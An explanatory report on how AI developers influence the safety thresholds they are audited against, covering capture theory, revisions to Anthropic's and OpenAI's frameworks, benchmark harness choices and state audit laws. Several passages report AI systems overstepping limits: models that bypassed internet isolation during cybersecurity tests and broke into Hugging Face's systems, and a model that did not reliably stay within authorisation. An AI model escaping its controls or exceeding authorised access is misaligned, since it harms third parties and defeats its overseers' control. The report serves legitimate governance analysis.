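# Captured thresholds in AI auditing: when the audited company influences the standard it is measured against

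## What an audit threshold is and how the audited party can move it

An audit is an examination of a company or system against a stated standard, ending in a conclusion others can rely on. Accountants audit company books, inspectors audit factories, and a few organisations now examine the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them. The conclusion is only as good as the standard. If the audited company can influence that standard, it can pass without making its product any safer, and the people who rely on the audit may never learn that the standard changed.

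### The parts of an audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party checks whether a company's statements are accurate, whether the company meets the applicable standards, or both. They say their proposal for auditing AI developers requires a meaningful set of safety and security standards to audit against and strong incentives for developers to comply.

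Suppose an AI developer promises in writing to guard a model more tightly once the model becomes good at breaking into computers. The promise is the standard. The measure is a set of 100 hacking tasks, together with the tools and time the model gets for them. The threshold is the value at which the result changes from pass to fail, or at which a duty begins, in this case 50 tasks solved. The model solves 43, and somebody decides that it has not crossed the threshold. That decision is the finding. The consequence is whatever follows from the finding, which here is that the developer may release the model without extra security.

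Some industries can base the threshold on accident records. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of expert discussions at the 2025 AI Action Summit in France, gives the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI has little comparable accident data, and general-purpose systems have so many uses that their risk is hard to estimate. Many developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that they can test for. The participants stressed that setting any such threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, and that a precise-looking number can conceal this value judgement. Because the choice is a value judgement, someone can nearly always argue for a slightly different number.

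The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took public comments on whether an audit is possible before people agree on criteria, and its *AI System Evaluations* (2024) records that the commenters were divided. Some warned of industry capture and of "audit-washing", a term Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined for using weak audit criteria to misrepresent what an AI system is like.

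### Regulatory capture and captured thresholds

*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, popularized the idea that industries steer their own regulation. Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the limits on truck size and weight that every US state had imposed by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where rail hauls were longer and trucks threatened the railroads less. His three variables (length of rail haul, number of farm trucks, quality of roads) accounted for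 about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though later writers have identified him with it. His best-known line has also drawn criticism. An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

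*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture more strictly. It occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, bends a regulation or the way officials apply it so that it repeatedly serves the industry at the public's expense. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough, since coincidence, official error or a sensible rule could produce the same benefit. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may make them miss real cases, but they think over-diagnosis is currently the more common mistake.

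They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of a regulation, but the public remains better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. This distinction matters for audits because a threshold that has shifted in a company's favour may still screen out the worst products. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, for whom capture covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention.

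This report uses "captured threshold" to mean a threshold that the party it applies to has shifted for its own benefit, by changing its scope, measure, value, finding or consequence. The term is a descriptive label and isn't established in this literature. It is narrower than regulatory capture in that the beneficiary has to be the audited party. The truck limits don't qualify, because the railroads pressed for them and the truckers had to obey them. The term is also wider in that it covers a company shifting a threshold in its own safety policy with no regulator involved. Proving that a shift amounts to capture is a separate and harder question.

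### Five points at which a threshold can move

Each point has an example in AI policy, but most of the examples show companies trying to move a threshold, or pressure to move one, without proving that it moved.

- Scope, meaning who or what the threshold applies to. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), interviewed experts who described industry attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act.
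- Measure. One of their interviewees, an AI ethics researcher, complained that companies present demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main test of ethical AI, when it captures only a sliver of the problem.
- Value. The same interviews mention attempts to raise the AI Act's compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a model counts as advanced. A higher number here also narrows the scope, since fewer models reach it.
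- Finding. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside AI companies on safety teams to sign off early so that a product can meet its release date.
- Consequence, which waivers, delays and amendments can all weaken while the number stays put. According to Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, the European Commission uncritically took up the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before the Act was fully in force.

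A company can weaken a threshold by changing only one of its parts. Even if the limit is strict, a narrow scope leaves out the products that would fail it, and an endless grace period lets the company break it without penalty.

### Four channels of influence

Money is the most visible channel of influence. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and their number rose by 120% that year. Companies also make political donations and pay for some posts inside government. Money can influence auditing more directly, because an auditor who depends on the audited company for fees has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

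A company can also influence a threshold by controlling information, which requires no favour from anyone. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how policymakers, knowing that they lack expertise, seek it from those who have it, chiefly large technology companies with a stake in the answer. A developer can also withhold information that outsiders would need to object. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of the sparse information OpenAI published about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. Brundage and colleagues report that for tests that need non-public access, developers negotiate individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result.

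Companies can also gain influence through shared staff and a shared outlook. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company. In seven of the 17 interviews, experts described the subtler influence of status, with officials deferring to people who build the technology or liking to be near a famous chief executive. But the experts disagreed about how much the movement of staff matters so far, and none suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry the way scholars have described among financial regulators.

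The remaining way a company can move a threshold is to threaten to leave or to stop cooperating. Birhane and colleagues cite cases in which AI companies withheld their digital services from a jurisdiction to pressure its regulators, and note that German authorities have discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies. Wei and colleagues leave private threats out of their analysis because they consider them less relevant to the United States. In voluntary testing, a company hardly needs to state the threat, because it can stop inviting the evaluator.

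This grouping condenses longer lists. Birhane and colleagues distinguish 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Their count shows which mechanisms appear in the news, and they state that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Sorting the articles also took considerable judgement. Working independently, the two annotators chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. The interviews also give reason for caution, because they took place in early 2024 and most of the experts did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many worried about the industry's influence.

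### How small revisions add up

A threshold can move a long way without anyone proposing a large change. When a product comes near the limit, complying means a delay, an expensive safeguard or a lost sale, so the company argues for a revision. The body that sets the limit, which may be the company itself, grants a modest one. The revised limit becomes the starting point for the next discussion, and the process repeats when the next product comes near it.

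Take a hypothetical risk limit of 100, where a higher number means more danger, and raise it by 10% at each of five revisions.

| Revision | Limit | Rise over the previous limit | Rise over the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

After *n* revisions the limit is 100 × 1.1ⁿ. Five revisions raise it to about 161 rather than 150, because each 10% is taken of a limit that has already risen. An eighth revision would more than double the original limit. No one ever has to defend a rise of 61%, because each proposal is for 10% and the obvious comparison is with the limit in force. An auditor who checks the product against the current limit can accurately report a pass every time.

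The arithmetic alone does not show that anything improper happened, because better evidence may justify a higher limit and early limits for a new technology are often guesses. The timing of requests for revision, however, should raise suspicion. A company has little reason to contest a limit that its products fall far below, so most requests will come once the limit has started to cost money, and nearly all will be for a higher limit. Even if each request has a respectable technical argument behind it, nobody with comparable resources is likely to be preparing the argument for a lower one.

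### The measure matters as much as the number

The same drift can happen while the written limit stays at 100 and looks just as strict. If the test underestimates risk by 38%, a product with a true risk of 161 scores just under 100 and passes.

Test conditions can greatly change an AI system's benchmark score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and goals for itself. On 3 September 2026 the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports the model's scores under two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember from one step to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's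 hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

A rule might require stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 80%. Astra would fall below that limit on the Standard harness and exceed it on the Provider Adapter, so whoever chose the harness would decide whether the safeguards were required. This holds at all six levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tested, with scores from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the Provider Adapter.

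Both choices have a reasonable defence. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because giving every company's model the same minimal interface allows a fair comparison. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the opposite case. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, whereas OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise the record. With those two settings on, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI was arguing for a higher score, as expected on a test of skill. A developer whose duties began at a score of 80% would have reason to want a lower one, and could use ARC Prize's argument about fair comparison to ask for the harness that produces it.

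The episode illustrates how measurement works, but it isn't evidence of capture, because no legal duty depends on the score, OpenAI argued its case in public, and ARC Prize published both sets of results and labelled the conditions for each.

### Gaming and carelessness

Two other failures can produce the same undeserved pass. In gaming, the company manipulates its result and leaves the standard unchanged. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, who call it "benchmaxxing" when evaluations are re-run under different conditions until the number improves. They were commenting on changes that OpenAI made to five published figures after Astra's launch. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI offered a milder reading, that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a release, while the model version and the test configuration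 are still changing. Gaming can differ only slightly from capture. A company that reports the best of ten runs is gaming the test, but if it persuades the standard-setter to accept the best of ten as the official result, it has captured the measure.

A careless auditor, by contrast, applies a sound standard badly, and the company may have done nothing to cause the error. But if the company went looking for a lenient auditor, which Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent, it has helped to move the finding.

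A flawless second auditor who repeated the work under the same written rules would expose a gamed or careless result and overturn a finding that the company had pushed through. But if the company had shifted the scope, the measure or the value, the second auditor would also report a pass, and would be right under the rules. Detecting such a shift requires comparing the current standard with something else, such as an earlier version or a floor, which is a minimum that an outside body sets and the audited party cannot lower.

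## Capability thresholds that AI developers write for themselves

The leading AI developers write many of the thresholds that apply to them, and they publish the old versions alongside the new, so an outsider can check whether a threshold has moved. The thresholds are part of safety frameworks, where a developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. GovAI describes these frameworks in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the EU.

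### How a framework works and who decides

A developer starts by naming a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The developer then tests the model, and someone judges from the results whether it has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer applies the safeguards for that level. Anthropic's safeguards for the weapons threshold include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

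Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The company therefore chooses the evaluations as well as the threshold, and it can choose the evaluations after it has seen the model.

At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risk and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rival models already pose similar risks. The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*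 (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the Trust as a body of financially disinterested trustees with general authority to elect a majority of the directors. This authority gives the trustees real influence over amendments, though the policy requires only that the board consult them.

Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Changes to the framework go through the same steps. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* assigned internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Google itself has since revised that document. None of the three companies needs an outsider's permission to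 decide that a model falls below a threshold.

### Anthropic's policy, version by version

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In a substantial revision in October 2024, it doubled the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six and dropped a required safety margin meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic had missed both requirements before relaxing them. It admitted in the same announcement that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It said that a three-month interval rewarded frequent tests over good ones, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with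 confidence.

In October 2024, Anthropic also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Under the revised policy, this ability would lead Anthropic to test the model further and prepare those safeguards faster, without requiring the company to apply them. But the same revision added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added another for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

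The next revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), took effect on 14 May and narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, the security half of the protections that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's change log, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to withstand, and the revision excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". Security that a skilled employee could defeat might therefore still meet the standard. On 22 May, eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

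Anthropic justified the revision by saying that the weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards in general, than through theft. It also thought employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the model. An outside security expert could assess this argument, which makes it better than a bare assertion. But Anthropic eased the requirement days before it first had to meet it, and that timing counts against the revision. No public evidence shows whether Opus 4 would have failed the older version.

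Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, of 24 February 2026, changed much more. In version 2.2, Anthropic had summarized its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had put adequate protections in place. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

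Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most clearly from its own plans when it comes to AI that automates research. It recommends that any developer with such a model be able to resist even well-resourced attackers, which it says would probably mean security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems. It does not promise to reach the recommended level before going ahead.

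Anthropic keeps some of the old pledge, with conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument.

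The older pledge, in version 2.2, also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 built the policy around that exception. Anthropic's reason is that if only careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, although the company describes the goals as "not hard commitments". In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, it began requiring itself to disclose every redaction in the public reports.

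In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, a change that is harder to classify as stricter or looser. A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently limits the development of such weapons. Replacing a world-leading specialist sounds harder than giving substantial help, the test that Anthropic adopted in 2025. But the user Anthropic now has in mind is a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, which has fewer resources than a state programme. The only reason in the log is that the new wording will "better track the threat model of concern".

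### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025, a day before it released its o3 model. The new version dropped persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tracks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it would instead handle the risks of persuasion through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and by watching for violations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

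The subject has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation as well as for cyber offence, loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A category that OpenAI drops from one document can reappear in another, so a fair comparison has to cover all the documents in force.

The revision also changed the rule on releases. Fortune wrote that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing a "high risk" one if it took suitable precautions. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if it judged that its safeguards had lowered the score to medium.

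In a new clause, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder noted that overall risk must not rise as a result. OpenAI also promised to confirm that the situation had changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than a plain right to match competitors, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met, and a single careless competitor could be enough to trigger the clause. The Decoder also pointed out that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

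OpenAI announced another revision in August 2026, after an accident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several of the company's models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests in July, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, states that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

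The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. A new form of monitoring became mandatory for the most capable training runs and adds roughly 20% to the computation they require. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Unlike the April 2025 revision, this one began with a documented failure and, as announced, imposes extra costs on the company.

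### How much of a finding is judgement

A developer can avoid a duty without changing its framework, by finding that its model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research show how much discretion this finding can involve.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had said much the same in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Two weeks after the decision, it removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

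The duty attached to that threshold largely survived. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already begun writing such reports for its strongest models without waiting to determine whether they had crossed it, and the new risk reports address the same danger. The company had lost confidence in its measure and, to its credit, had stopped relying on it alone.

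There are now two ways to meet the research threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier pace, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research, with further acceleration likely. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Twice the pace means two such years of progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

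Anthropic has revised this definition twice. In April 2026 it specified that the pace of capability improvement had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. On 8 July it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools, because it wants the threshold to capture the start of a self-reinforcing process. Both clarifications fit that purpose, and both rule out an easier way to reach the threshold. The next risk report assessed models as of 15 July, a week after the second clarification.

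In that report, published in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read the unredacted version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private report: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought, however, that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

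In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. So METR's review shows that informed people could defend either answer, not that Anthropic chose the wrong one. The policy left that choice to Anthropic.

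The available measurements could not settle the matter. METR's wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), put progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3, which extends well above and below the threshold. He also compares the figures in Anthropic's system cards. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and a card for one of its Haiku models gave about 1.7. Counting recent internal models raises the figure to about 1.9, so the result depends partly on which models Anthropic counts.

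Whether progress counts as having doubled also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the speed-up of 2025. If so, that faster year belongs in the baseline, which makes the baseline harder to double.

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. A separate METR review, of the risk that models act against their users' intentions, had stricter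 terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted material, went further than her colleagues. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote on 6 November that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Four days later, Anthropic announced in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", and said it had not relied on observations of current ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, had stated that this model did not meet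 the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on expected acceleration. But Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision, so outsiders cannot reproduce this finding, just as they cannot reproduce the earlier one.

Under the policy, if a risk report covers models that have crossed the threshold and Anthropic redacts important parts of the public version, Anthropic must show every section to at least one outside reviewer with only legally necessary redactions. It may divide the sections among several reviewers. Crossing the threshold can also trigger the conditional promises to delay development. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a report on the previous version of the filing,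 says Anthropic was considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models.

### Findings that went against the developer

Anthropic's November decision is one of several findings that a company trying to avoid its thresholds would not have made. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution when it released the model in May 2025, before it had established that the model required it. It also treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.4, that means maintaining protections at least as strong as ASL-3, with filters that can also inconvenience legitimate customers.

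In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had begun to warn of this possibility in August, while the model was still unreleased, and had paused work on it that did not meet tighter controls. A company that wanted only to ship quickly could have disputed the evidence or chosen a less revealing test.

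Despite the finding, OpenAI began a limited rollout of Astra two days after the announcement, with a public version that refuses advanced requests about hacking. Its 2025 framework required it to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI itself specified those safeguards, and it had already announced that it was rewriting the framework. So although the finding was inconvenient for OpenAI, the company still controlled what it had to do in response.

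OpenAI gave up more with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The reported reason concerns the model's behaviour rather than a capability threshold, but the decision is good evidence that a developer's own testing can stop a release.

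### The defence that revision is learning

Developers argue that they wrote their early thresholds before the relevant evidence existed and would be foolish to keep them once they knew better. Anthropic (2026) wrote when it announced version 3.0 that it had "learned a great deal" in more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The self-copying threshold is a fair example. Anthropic says it set this threshold as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats, and later concluded that the abilities it had described did not call for ASL-3. A fixed test can also miss a danger that its designers did not foresee.

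If a developer revises its rules in response to evidence, some revisions should make the rules stricter, the revisions should not tend to coincide with the developer's own difficulties, and the stated reasons should cite new evidence about the danger. The main revisions compare as follows.

| Revision | Timing | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: longer interval between tests, no fixed margin | After it missed both requirements | Looser | Better tests need more time; the margin cannot be predicted |
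| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion removed, rival clause added | A day before the release of o3 | Looser | Focus on the most important risks; a rival may change the overall risk |
| Anthropic, May 2025: more insiders excluded from ASL-3 | Eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4 | Looser | Theft by employees adds little to the risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026: pledge to pause made conditional | Two weeks after it called its AI research findings too subjective | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Pausing alone could leave the world less safe |
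| Anthropic, July 2026: AI research threshold redefined | A week before the date its risk report assessed | Harder to cross | Capture only acceleration that feeds on itself |
| OpenAI, August 2026: rewrite announced | After the Hugging Face break-in | Stricter, as announced | Internal testing has become more dangerous |

No outside body had to consent to any of these changes. The table leaves out several smaller changes that made Anthropic's policy stricter, such as the new thresholds of 2025 and the Trust's powers over outside review, so it makes the record look more one-sided than it is. Timing alone is weak evidence, because companies that release models every few months will often revise a policy shortly before a release. An upcoming release also gives staff a good reason to reread the rules and notice their flaws.

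The learning defence works best for changes like the one in May 2025, when Anthropic made a claim about how an attack would happen that others could test. It fits the February 2026 change poorly, because Anthropic justified that change by arguing that competition could make a promise to pause counterproductive. It did not claim that powerful models had turned out to be less dangerous or that its old safeguards were unnecessary. The argument may be correct, but it is about what one company can reasonably promise, and evidence about the models would not settle it.

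Anthropic also commissions a third-party review of its compliance with the policy about once a year. The company says the review covers procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes", so none of these revisions would count against the company.

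## Audit laws for frontier AI and what they measure the developer against

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Much of the auditor's work will be to compare the developer's conduct with a safety framework that the developer wrote, so the audited company still sets most of the standard it is measured against.

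An adherence audit checks whether a company followed its own policy, while an adequacy audit checks whether the policy itself is good enough by an outside standard. The yearly review of procedural compliance that Anthropic voluntarily commissions is an adherence audit. How easily a developer can change the standard also depends on who writes it, who may amend the developer's framework and how quickly, and who selects and pays the auditor.

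### A framework weakened in March and audited in April

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra security for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. In late February a new model solves 61. On 10 March the developer raises the threshold to 70. It releases the model without the extra security on 20 March, and the auditor arrives in April.

| Standard the auditor applies | Extra security required from | Model's score | Result |
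|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence: the framework in force since 10 March | 70 tasks | 61 | Pass |
| Adequacy: a federal minimum of 55 | 55 tasks | 61 | Fail |
| Adequacy: a federal minimum of 75 | 75 tasks | 61 | Pass |

The adherence auditor has to apply the version that was in force when the model was released. A careful auditor would mention the March revision in the report but could not call it a breach. If the developer had released the model on 5 March, under the old limit, the auditor would have had to report a violation. The developer avoids that result by revising the limit before releasing the model.

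Under a federal minimum of 55, the adequacy auditor finds two faults. The framework is too lax, because it allows a model to reach 70 before the duty begins, and the model should have had the extra security. Under a minimum of 75, the auditor would pass both, so an adequacy audit is only as strict as the outside standard it applies. The outside body also has to set the test. If the developer could still choose the hacking tasks, it could pick harder ones, lower the model's score to 48, below the minimum of 55, and avoid the extra security.

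### Two state laws without a compulsory audit

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the state's Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 813* (2026). That audit would have tested only whether a developer complied with its own safety protocol. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill became law.

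New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with California's law because both generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. Both states can penalise a developer that ignores its duties, but rely mainly on the developer's own account of whether it has met them.

### Illinois

The Illinois law, SB 315, closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but adds a yearly audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 and covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. It adds that only the state's Attorney General can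 enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The law prescribes the subjects a developer's framework must cover, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists as catastrophic-risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer decides what to promise on each subject and must update the framework every year. An auditor could object to a framework that omitted cybersecurity, so the audit does slightly more than check the company against its own promises. But an auditor checking compliance has no numerical standard for faulting a weak cybersecurity section.

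The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. "Substantially" and "material" leave room for judgement, so the auditor may have to decide whether a test that finished three days late is worth reporting. The developer publishes a high-level summary, and the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the report. The Assembly committee notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill.

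### California's voluntary system

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about the people who audit AI. Neither obliges a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

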